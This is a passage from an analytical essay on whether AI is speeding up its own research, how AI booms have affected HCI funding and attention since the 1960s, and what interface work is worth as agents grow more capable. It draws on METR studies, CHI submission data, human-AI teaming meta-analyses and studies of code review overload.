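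Revenue can mislead in a similar way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company's share of revenue rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. Suppose one firm earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

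### Naam's doubts

Naam estimated in his September essay that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps improve AI, and he expected very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argued that there was no sign of acceleration, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that companies might need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

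METR's November findings answer part of this. Progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic appears to have sped up considerably, and AI appears to have helped increase the pace, not just maintain it. The change is much easier to see in the scores of unreleased models, which Naam did not have access to in September. His point about resources still partly holds, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout. METR concluded only that the growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration.

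The November assessment barely weakens Naam's doubts about real research. His follow-up that month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that actual work is messier than the tests, and that AI can manage only much shorter tasks in it. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecasters had projected. Naam thinks tests mislead because their designers have to choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of what researchers do.

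This is Naam's interpretation of the companies' figures, and four months is a short period. People may also give a better system harder or vaguer tasks, so its measured success at work can stay flat while its abilities grow. Still, his objection applies to METR's index, which consists of checkable tasks. He used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Both findings could therefore be correct, since one is about test scores at Anthropic and the other is about everyday research at OpenAI.

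A doubling also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In a simple model, people's own work brings 10 points of progress a year, the help from those points brings another 4, the help from those 4 brings 1.6, and so on. The extra gains shrink toward zero, and the total approaches 16.7, which is 1.67 times what people would have achieved without AI. That is close to the 1.6 in the middle of METR's figures. A loop that returned a tenth to a fifth of each gain, roughly what Naam's estimate suggests, would make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. By this rough calculation, METR's central figures point to a stronger loop than Naam's, but one that still returns less than half of what it would need to sustain itself. The lower end of METR's range fits Naam's estimate quite well.

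### When people expect full automation

METR's findings led many people to bring their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz wrote that a roughly twofold speed-up had arrived several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. OpenAI is aiming for a system that can advance AI research by March 2028.

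Todd's extrapolation relies on a share that rose from below 1% to 26% in six months. That share has to level off before it reaches 100%, and companies usually automate the easiest work first. The remaining research may include the judgements that METR found AI could not yet make alone. If AI led 90% of the work and people still took as long to do the other 10%, research could be at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI became.

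*METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, even though it predicts that progress will slow before then. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than Todd's date. Naam gives no single year but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion anytime soon. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith called himself agnostic about an explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike.

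The forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different events in mind. A company could let AI lead most of its research in 2027 and still need people for years afterwards, and full automation of AI research would not immediately produce a machine that outdoes people at everything. Forecasters also disagree about obstacles. METR saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as new information arrived.

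The recent record favours people who expected a larger speed-up. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The fastest forecasts could still be wrong, because a researcher who underestimated the speed-up in 2026 could be right that the gains will fade.

### A single step or a loop

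In its first year, a one-off improvement can look like a self-sustaining loop. The arrival of reinforcement learning also sped up progress, and the post on time horizons predicts that this effect will fade as spending on reinforcement learning reaches its natural limit. Similarly, once every researcher has a good AI assistant and has learned to use it, the pace of progress might settle at twice its former level.

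The change in pace from one generation of models to the next would distinguish the two. In the simple picture above, the pace rises from 10 points a year to 14, then 15.6, then 16.2, which are increases of 40%, 11% and 4%. The shrinking increases mean the loop is fading, even though the pace is still rising. The loop would be feeding itself if each comparable gain in ability instead raised the pace by a further 40%, giving 10, 14, 19.6 and 27.4 points a year.

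The comparison works only if other inputs keep growing at their old rates. That may be hard to arrange. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company was preparing in November for what could be the largest share offering ever, and the proceeds could pay for a lot of computing power. Anthropic's researchers could avoid this problem by giving similar teams the same chips and unsolved research problems, with successive models as assistants, and timing each team. A percentage saving in time that kept growing with each new model would be evidence of a loop.

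## Whether AI's promises have taken money, people and attention from interface work

Interface work can lose money, people or attention, and each kind of loss needs its own evidence. It loses money when a funder cuts its budget to enlarge another, and people when students, researchers or designers take up different work. It can lose attention even if its funding and staff stay the same. For example, an HCI laboratory could keep all its grants and staff but switch from studying menus to studying chatbots.

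Grudin made the most detailed case for displacement in his history of AI and HCI, which Maudet relied on for earlier decades. He argued that the two fields competed for the same money and talent. HCI languished when AI was in favour and thrived during AI winters, when funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply.

### Booms and winters

By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed people who expected quick progress in AI. The managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, looking for new uses for two enormous computers, gave Ivan Sutherland access, and he built Sketchpad. On Grudin's account, a lull in AI therefore helped produce the first graphical user interface.

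The lull was short. In 1962 Licklider became director of the computing office at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and AI then got extraordinary support. MIT's Project MAC, for example, received $14 million in 1963 and over $20 million a year by the late 1960s. (These sums, and Grudin's figures for the agency's spending in the 1980s, are in 2009 dollars.) ARPA kept adding AI laboratories, while HCI researchers struggled to compete for funds and students.

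The next AI winter began in the mid-1970s and lasted almost a decade. British funding for AI nearly vanished after the government's Lighthill Report of 1973, which readers took as a very negative verdict on the field. In 1975 ARPA ended its large programme on speech understanding. Meanwhile, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox, IBM, Bell Labs and the University of California San Diego. In 1982 HCI researchers founded SIGCHI, the ACM group that runs CHI, now the field's largest conference.

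AI recovered after Japan launched a national AI programme, the Fifth Generation, in 1981. The US Congress amended antitrust law so that companies could found MCC, a research consortium centred on AI. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, ran a Strategic Computing Initiative whose annual funding reached $400 million in 1988. About 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in AI in 1985. Grudin wrote that graphical interfaces were exciting too, but that AI dominated funding and media attention.

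By the end of the 1980s DARPA had spent $2 billion without getting the driverless vehicle, pilot's assistant or battlefield management system that researchers had promised, and it cut the funding. Attendance at AAAI, the main American AI conference, fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 a year from 1986 to 1988 to fewer than 2,000 in 1991 and slightly under 1,000 by 2009. During the 1990s many computer science departments made HCI part of their core teaching and hired HCI staff, and the number of HCI graduate students rose as the number in AI fell.

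Grudin attributed the rivalry partly to AI researchers' expectations. Around 1970, leading figures expected a machine with broad human abilities within about fifteen years. If they were right, such machines would soon solve any remaining problems of interaction design, along with the world's other problems. People who believed this had little use for research on screen layouts, command names and text editors. In the 1980s, AI researchers and journalists regularly announced that people would soon operate computers mainly through speech and ordinary language, which implied that research on other interfaces was largely pointless.

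His best example comes from MCC, where one project promised a machine that would educate itself within ten years. The consortium turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise to increase productivity tenfold. A new screen that doubled clerks' productivity would have failed that test.

### How far the history supports the charge

Grudin gives dollar figures for AI but none for HCI, so a reader can trace funding only for AI. He also took part in the events as an HCI researcher in several AI groups. He wrote that history is more about adopting a perspective than about being right or wrong.

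HCI would probably have grown during the AI winters anyway, because computers were getting cheaper and more people were using them. If that alone had given HCI an 80% chance of growing in any given period, it would have grown in all three AI downturns about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even if the downturns had no effect on it. Cheaper computers helped HCI and also directly hurt the AI business, without either field taking anything from the other. Many AI researchers in the 1980s used expensive machines built for the programming language LISP, and the companies that made them collapsed once LISP ran about as well on a Macintosh.

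HCI also grew during the AI boom of the 1980s. SIGCHI held its first conference in 1983, and after the Macintosh succeeded in 1985, computer scientists joined the psychologists who had dominated the field. The American and British governments paid for considerable research on making speech systems and expert systems easier to use. MCC hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, but its projects included AI research, which took much of their attention.

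The clearest transfers of money happened during an AI winter, the opposite of what the pattern predicts. In the early 1990s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) redirected much of the budget of its Human Interaction Program to AI topics. One of its managers told Grudin that his proudest accomplishment was doubling the already sizable funding for research on natural language. AI researchers whom DARPA had dropped also persuaded another NSF manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems, to the dismay of a senior official who found out later. In both cases one field lost money to the other. But the AI researchers wanted the money because they had lost their usual sponsor, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at the NSF expected an intelligence explosion.

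ARPA's spending in the 1960s did not depend on such a belief either. Licklider thought it might be centuries before machines could manage without people, and his office funded Engelbart's laboratory as well as AI. Project MAC also developed time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively. Grudin himself links the revivals of AI funding to foreign rivals, first the Soviet Union after it launched Sputnik and later Japan.

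General optimism about AI could still have taken resources from HCI. A research manager who expects computers to understand speech within five years has a reason to stop paying for research on menus, whether or not she expects an intelligence explosion. The connection with the singularity hypothesis is closest around 1970, when some AI researchers expected machines to start teaching themselves at great speed. Grudin quotes these forecasts beside the funding figures but does not identify any grant awarded or refused because of them.

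Others who worked in both fields saw less competition between them. Lieberman (2009), in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, argued that the two had been intertwined since the earliest computers and shared the goal of making machines more useful to people. He accepted that AI researchers often built interfaces hastily because they were more interested in their learning algorithms. This did take attention from interfaces, but he attributed it to ordinary professional interest rather than to any forecast about AI.

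Lieberman also noted that Microsoft had about 8,000 people testing software and still routinely released programs with hundreds of known usability problems. A company can spend heavily on testing and still sell bad interfaces, so a bad interface is poor evidence that somebody diverted money from interface work. This weakens Lanier's argument that annoying software is a sign of a harmful belief about AI.

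### HCI research in the present boom

Submissions to CHI have more than doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a period when HCI should have languished if the old pattern still held. CHI 2024's *Papers Track, Post-Submission Report* (2023) gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, 2025) gives those for the next two years.

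| Conference year | Papers submitted | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,579 | |
| 2023 | 3,182 | +23% |
| 2024 | 4,046 | +27% |
| 2025 | 5,014 | +24% |
| 2026 | 6,730 | +34% |

Part of the rise is a recovery from the pandemic, which reduced submissions from 2021 to 2023. Researchers submit papers in the autumn before the conference, so the 23% increase for 2023 came before ChatGPT existed.

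Language models may also have made papers quicker to write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers that CHI published between 1982 and 2026. Certain words that language models overuse became much more common around 2024 and then declined. The prose had started to become denser before these tools were available, and the researchers concluded that language models accelerated the change. Because they studied style, their results cannot show how many of the extra papers exist only because writing got easier. But submissions can double without anyone joining the field if each researcher now submits two papers instead of one.

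The number of accepted papers also rose, from 1,249 in 2025 (CHI 2025, 2025) to 1,702 in 2026 (CHI 2026, *Papers Chairs’ Welcome*), an increase of 36%. But the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in both years, so more submissions led to more accepted papers.

AI research has grown faster still. AAAI received about 9,000 submissions for its 2023 conference and nearly 29,000 for 2026. CHI received about 35 submissions for every 100 at AAAI in 2023 and about 23 in 2026, even though HCI's own output doubled. The AI boom displaced HCI work only if HCI would have grown even more without it, and these counts cannot show whether it would have.

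Shifts in attention are easier to see within HCI. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found a noticeable increase in papers about large language models (LLMs) at CHI and at UIST, a conference on interface technology. By 2024, such papers made up more than 60% of the total at the main conferences on language processing, but a far lower proportion at CHI. A systematic review, *the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), identified 153 papers about LLMs among the 4,077 that CHI published from 2020 to 2024, or just under 4%.

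The present share is probably much higher than that average, because most of those papers date from before ChatGPT and the count leaves out work on other kinds of AI. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, which would be the most informative years.

CHI's subcommittee counts are only indirect evidence of whether AI has drawn attention from interface work. Authors send each paper to one of eighteen subcommittees, and Mayer and colleagues found that submissions to all but two increased significantly in 2026. The largest were Learning, with 537 papers, Health, with 507, and Design, with 485. A study of a chatbot that teaches algebra would probably count under Learning, so growth there could reflect interest in AI, in education or in both. The exceptions were Visualization, with 189 papers, and Developing Novel Devices, with 135. Their share of submissions fell, though researchers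 in both fields have other conferences to go to.

Reviewers don't seem to favour technical work on AI either. The subcommittee for Computational Interaction, which covers algorithmic methods, invited revisions of only 27% of its papers, the lowest rate at the conference. Critical Computing, which examines the social effects of technology, invited revisions of 51%, the highest rate. Computational Interaction may simply have received more weak papers.

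The change of subject is clearer at a smaller conference. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) reviewed twelve years of research at a conference on crowdsourcing and human computation, in which many people each do a small part of a task that is hard for computers. The conference's papers have gradually moved from these themes towards AI, explanations of AI systems, conversational software and decisions that people make with AI. The review calls this a broadening, not yet a revolution. Many of the new subjects concern how people use and understand machines, so a researcher who moves from crowdsourcing to conversational software may still be doing interface research.

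In 2009 Grudin explained why the old rivalry might end. CHI researchers concentrate on technology as it comes into widespread use, and for decades AI ran on expensive machines that few people used. He expected AI to move into the mainstream of HCI once it worked on ordinary computers, and this has largely happened. Measured by the number of papers, HCI has not languished in this boom, but its researchers have given a growing part of their attention to AI.

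### Grants and designers

Money is harder to track than papers. There seems to be no published series comparing public grants for HCI and AI from 2023 to 2026, so nobody can say with confidence whether the NSF's transfers of the early 1990s have happened again. Even with a full list of grants, someone would have to decide how to classify projects that belong to both fields, such as one on how doctors check an AI system's diagnosis. An official could move money from HCI to AI just by relabeling such projects.

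Government research budgets across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 0.6% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2024, while submissions to CHI grew by about a quarter a year. Public money for HCI is therefore unlikely to have grown as fast as submissions. When budgets barely grow, most of the money for additional AI grants has to come from other research, which could be HCI but could equally be chemistry or an older branch of computer science.

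Private investment in AI is much larger, and what caused it matters to the charge. Critics sometimes argue that warnings about AI catastrophe increase excitement and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people interested in generative AI and willing to invest in it, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe. If this is right, talk of superintelligence was partly a result of the boom, and would have grown alongside the investment even if it had no influence on investors. It is also unclear that most of the money invested in AI companies would otherwise have gone to interface research.

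AI companies value at least some design. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, who had led design at Apple. But that is a single purchase. A useful measure of hiring would have to count the designers at AI companies and record where they came from and whether their old employers replaced them.

Lieberman gives a commercial reason to expect AI companies to hire such people. He described several projects that put predictive algorithms into ordinary interfaces and at first confused their users. The systems became much easier to use after the developers added feedback, visualisations and explanations. He warned that without that work, users and funders may reject AI altogether when the real fault is in the interface. A company that has invested billions of dollars in a model has a strong interest in preventing this, whatever its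 managers think about the singularity.

### Public concern about present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested the effect on public attention more directly, though they studied warnings about catastrophe and not interface design. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025).

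The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

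The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be, though only the third experiment included all three measures.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. In every group of the third experiment, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms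 than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After adjustment, a difference that large would arise about 5.1% of the time if the headlines had no effect, just above the usual 5% limit. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, they found a rise of 0.11 points, well within what chance could produce. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to pass an unadjusted 5% limit by chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, but a small effect remains possible.

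Some readers have taken the study to settle more than it does. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. Years of news coverage might affect people differently, and so might a conversation with a colleague they admire.

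Other evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not hold public attention especially well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They found that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy organisations, which gives them experience with such messages but also a stake in which ones work.

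None of this can show what happens to research budgets. A participant can rate both catastrophe and bias 9 out of 10, since raising one score doesn't lower the other, but a funder with $10 million who gives $7 million to AI has only $3 million left for HCI, however highly she rates both. The people who make funding decisions are also few and specialised. If twenty officials at a funding agency came to believe that intelligent machines would soon make interface research unnecessary, HCI could lose a large part of its grants without any change in public opinion.

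*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. An institution could do this even if all its members still worried about those harms, because its meetings and staff time are limited.

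The experiments also tested the effects of fear, which don't address Grudin's explanation. The AI researchers he described neglected screens and commands because they were optimistic that intelligent machines would make such work unnecessary, and a headline about human extinction doesn't encourage that optimism. A closer test would show research managers a confident forecast that AI will soon understand whatever its users want, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between better models and better interfaces.

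## What interface work is worth as machines grow more capable

The distraction charge also holds only if the lost interface work was worth more than whatever replaced it. Today's software cannot settle this, because a project started now will serve people using the machines of 2028 or later. If those people need few screens, the critics are defending work that will soon have little value.

### Agents that use the screens for us

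A traveller booking a flight to Lisbon today searches several websites, each with a search form, calendar and payment page that designers have worked on. If an agent books the flight, she sees none of those pages, and the designers' work doesn't help her. Someone who expects agents to take over most errands like this within a few years, and an intelligence explosion soon after, can argue that talented designers should stop improving pages that will soon have no human visitors and help prepare for the explosion instead.

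In *Hello AI Agents*, a February 2025 article, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen argued for the first half of this view. He is best known for ten principles of interface design, so he has no obvious reason to belittle the subject. He predicted that people will eventually deal only with their own agents, which will use websites and programs for them, and that a website's appearance will then hardly matter.

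His best argument is that agents can already use pages that designers made for people. Earlier attempts to build a "semantic web" required companies to publish a second, machine-readable version of their information. Few companies did, because few customers had software to read it, and few customers wanted the software because there was little to read. Agents avoid this problem because they can read the existing pages.

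He also thinks agents will serve disabled people better than designers have. Web accessibility guidelines date from 1999, and he thinks they have failed. An agent could describe a page to a blind user in whatever way suits that person. If he is right, some of the people ordinary interfaces serve worst would benefit from the decline of those interfaces.

The change had barely begun when he wrote. He cited a study of 3,000 websites in which 63% had received visits from AI agents, but agents made up only 0.2% of the average site's traffic. He expected superintelligence in 2030, but thought companies would have to keep websites usable by people for at least ten more years because many customers would be slow to adopt agents. A website project that took two years would therefore be useful for about eight years.

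Nielsen advised designers of agents to tell users what the agent cannot do, explain its decisions, let people confirm or undo important actions, and test the design on users. He did not tell them to prepare for an explosion. His own experience shows why some of this advice matters. He had a research tool compile a comparison of agents from 35 sources, which took 38 minutes, and then clicked a few of its citations to check them. The tool saved him from using 35 websites, but he still needed an interface that led him back to the evidence.

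Three months later, in *No More User Interface?*, Nielsen described the work he expects to remain. He expects designers to decide how people set an agent's permissions and spending limits, monitor several agents at once, and pause an agent or reverse what it did. They will also need records for tracing mistakes when agents from different companies deal with one another. All of this is still interface design, so his forecast implies that some interface work will become obsolete and some will become more valuable.

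A defender of the stronger view could reply that little interface work will remain, because a handful of AI companies could design the controls for everyone's agent, whereas thousands of airlines, shops and banks employ designers now. That may well reduce the number of jobs, but the remaining designers' decisions would affect far more people. A confusing spending limit could cost every user of a popular agent money, while an airline's badly designed calendar inconveniences only its own customers.

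*The Interface is Not Dying*, an essay on Substack, rejects the forecast itself, noting that people have predicted the end of the graphical interface for about thirty years. It traces the hope to an older idea called "Do What I Mean", in which a computer works out a request from its context instead of stopping the user to correct obvious mistakes. The essay's main example is a comedy sketch about two Scotsmen in a voice-operated lift that cannot understand their accents. A sketch about older speech recognition is weak evidence about current AI, and earlier predictions failed partly because the software was too weak. The essay's better point is that a device with no visible workings gives people nothing to correct when it misunderstands them. It recommends "seamful" design, which shows users a system's limits and mistakes.

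In *Enabling human-centered AI*, Xu and Dainoff (2021) likewise argued that AI needs more design work than older software did, partly because its behaviour is harder to predict. They complained that designers often join AI projects only after others have settled the requirements. Like the essay, their article argues for the value of design without measuring it. Experiments on people working with AI provide better evidence, although most test the person and the AI together rather than the interface alone.

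### Whether people improve on the machine's work

A person and a machine together may do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. If so, an employer who cares only about the result should use the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, to compare tests with different scoring. On average, teams of a person and an AI scored 0.64 higher than the person alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

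Teams of a person and an AI outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the person, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks:

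| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A simple calculation shows how much a better design might add. If the person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong about a hotel review 12% of the time (0.27 × 0.45). A team that always followed whichever partner was right would score 88%, compared with the actual teams' 69%. No real interface could achieve this, because it would have to know the answer, but a well-designed one could help people notice cases where the AI tends to fail.

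The possible gain from cooperation shrinks as the machine improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the person still 55%, perfect cooperation would score about 99.5%, only half a point more than the AI alone. This supports the view that interfaces for joint decisions will lose value. Half a point can still matter when a system makes many decisions, since it would mean about 5,500 fewer errors per million.

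Newer AI has not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

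In the update, teams did better by both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a clear result. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the older experiments, but in the newer ones they were associated with a larger improvement over the person alone. A designer might conclude that people should do more than accept or reject a finished answer. For example, an agent could match a bookkeeper's invoices while she decides what to do about suppliers who keep overcharging.

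These are associations, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their agents can miss studies or miscopy numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because they included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

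The experiments also give the machine an advantage it lacks in ordinary work, because researchers have the correct answers and can calculate that the AI was right 73% of the time. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system doesn't have the correct diagnoses for future patients, so someone has to find out whether the system is accurate enough to run unsupervised, and notice if it gets worse. People may also stay involved for legal or moral reasons, or because the machine's aims differ from theirs. Comparing accuracy does not measure how useful an interface is for these purposes.

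### Trials with software developers

Programmers have used capable AI longer than people in most other professions. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them faster.

METR (2026), which had run that trial, began a second one in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

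METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

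Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

The two trials are more useful to designers for deciding how to test a tool than for deciding which tool to build. The tool in the first trial slowed its users down, but a designer who had only asked them would have concluded that it saved them time. In the second trial, developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. An interface for this kind of work should help a person who returns to a job after an hour quickly see what the agent has done. Designers of older programs rarely had this problem, because those programs waited for the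 user's input.

Surveys have the same weakness as other self-reports. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same task, which avoids the problem of developers holding tasks back. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

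This pilot tested a single task, but it suggests that a better model can nearly halve the time a person needs. Few interface changes would save as much time, so the result is some evidence for spending additional money on models. However, the experiment did not vary the interface, so it did not measure how much the same people would have gained from a better way to direct the model or compare its results. A study could measure this by adding two groups that use the same two models through a different interface.

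### When output outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a 28-month study of a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

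Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and the rest of the rise reflects company-wide changes. Most of the gain came gradually, as developers became more experienced with the tools. The added pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

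The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get a human approval without any comment. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

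The percentages hide how much more reviewing people did. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

By this rough calculation, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, even as automation took over much of the work. If a better screen saved a reviewer one minute per change, it would have saved 89 minutes at the start and 211 at the end. A tool for checking AI's work gains value as long as output grows faster than the share people check falls. If output rose tenfold and people checked one change in five, they would check 200 for every 89 at the start. If they checked only one in fifty, they would check 20, and the tool would have lost most of its value.

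The company may have lost little by reviewing less. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. Someone who thinks human review is becoming unnecessary could reasonably cite these results. The researchers take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures miss undiscovered defects and code that gradually becomes harder to change. They also studied only one company, which had unusually favourable conditions.

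*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers to test whether those who used AI for code review had less trouble with the volume of pull requests. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem, but they do not rule out that it helps. The teams with the most pull requests may have adopted AI review first, and they could still be struggling afterwards, though less than before.

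The same pattern matters more when the code is part of AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%.

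Part of this difference has little to do with AI. Fleet operators had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any pull requests by AI. The 8-point gap also disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people account for much of it. Still, the fleet operators' review rate has fallen far below its earlier level.

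Public projects show something similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of judging the code independently. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

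Together, these studies suggest that reviewers need help deciding where to look. When reviewers at He's company had twice as many changes to review, they wrote about as many comments as before and approved most of the extra changes without comment. An interface could put changes to payment or security code first, show what an automated reviewer has already checked, and ask for a person's judgement only where it might change the outcome. The studies establish that people are short of attention, but none tested whether such an interface would help.

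AI research still depends on people, since METR found that AI speeds up work at Anthropic mainly by assisting researchers. Better interfaces might speed up the self-improvement loop if they let those researchers direct and check several experiments at once. Interface work could therefore help bring an intelligence explosion closer, a possibility that critics of the forecast rarely consider.

### Surroundings built for the machine

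Developers can also improve a model's harness, the software around it. If Engelbart was right that ability belongs to a whole system and not only to the mind at its centre, the same model should do better with a harness that gives it the right information at each step. But a harness serves the model, and does not help a person understand what the model is doing, choose its goals or stop it. A higher score with a new harness would therefore show that the software around a model affects its performance, but would not measure the value of a human interface.

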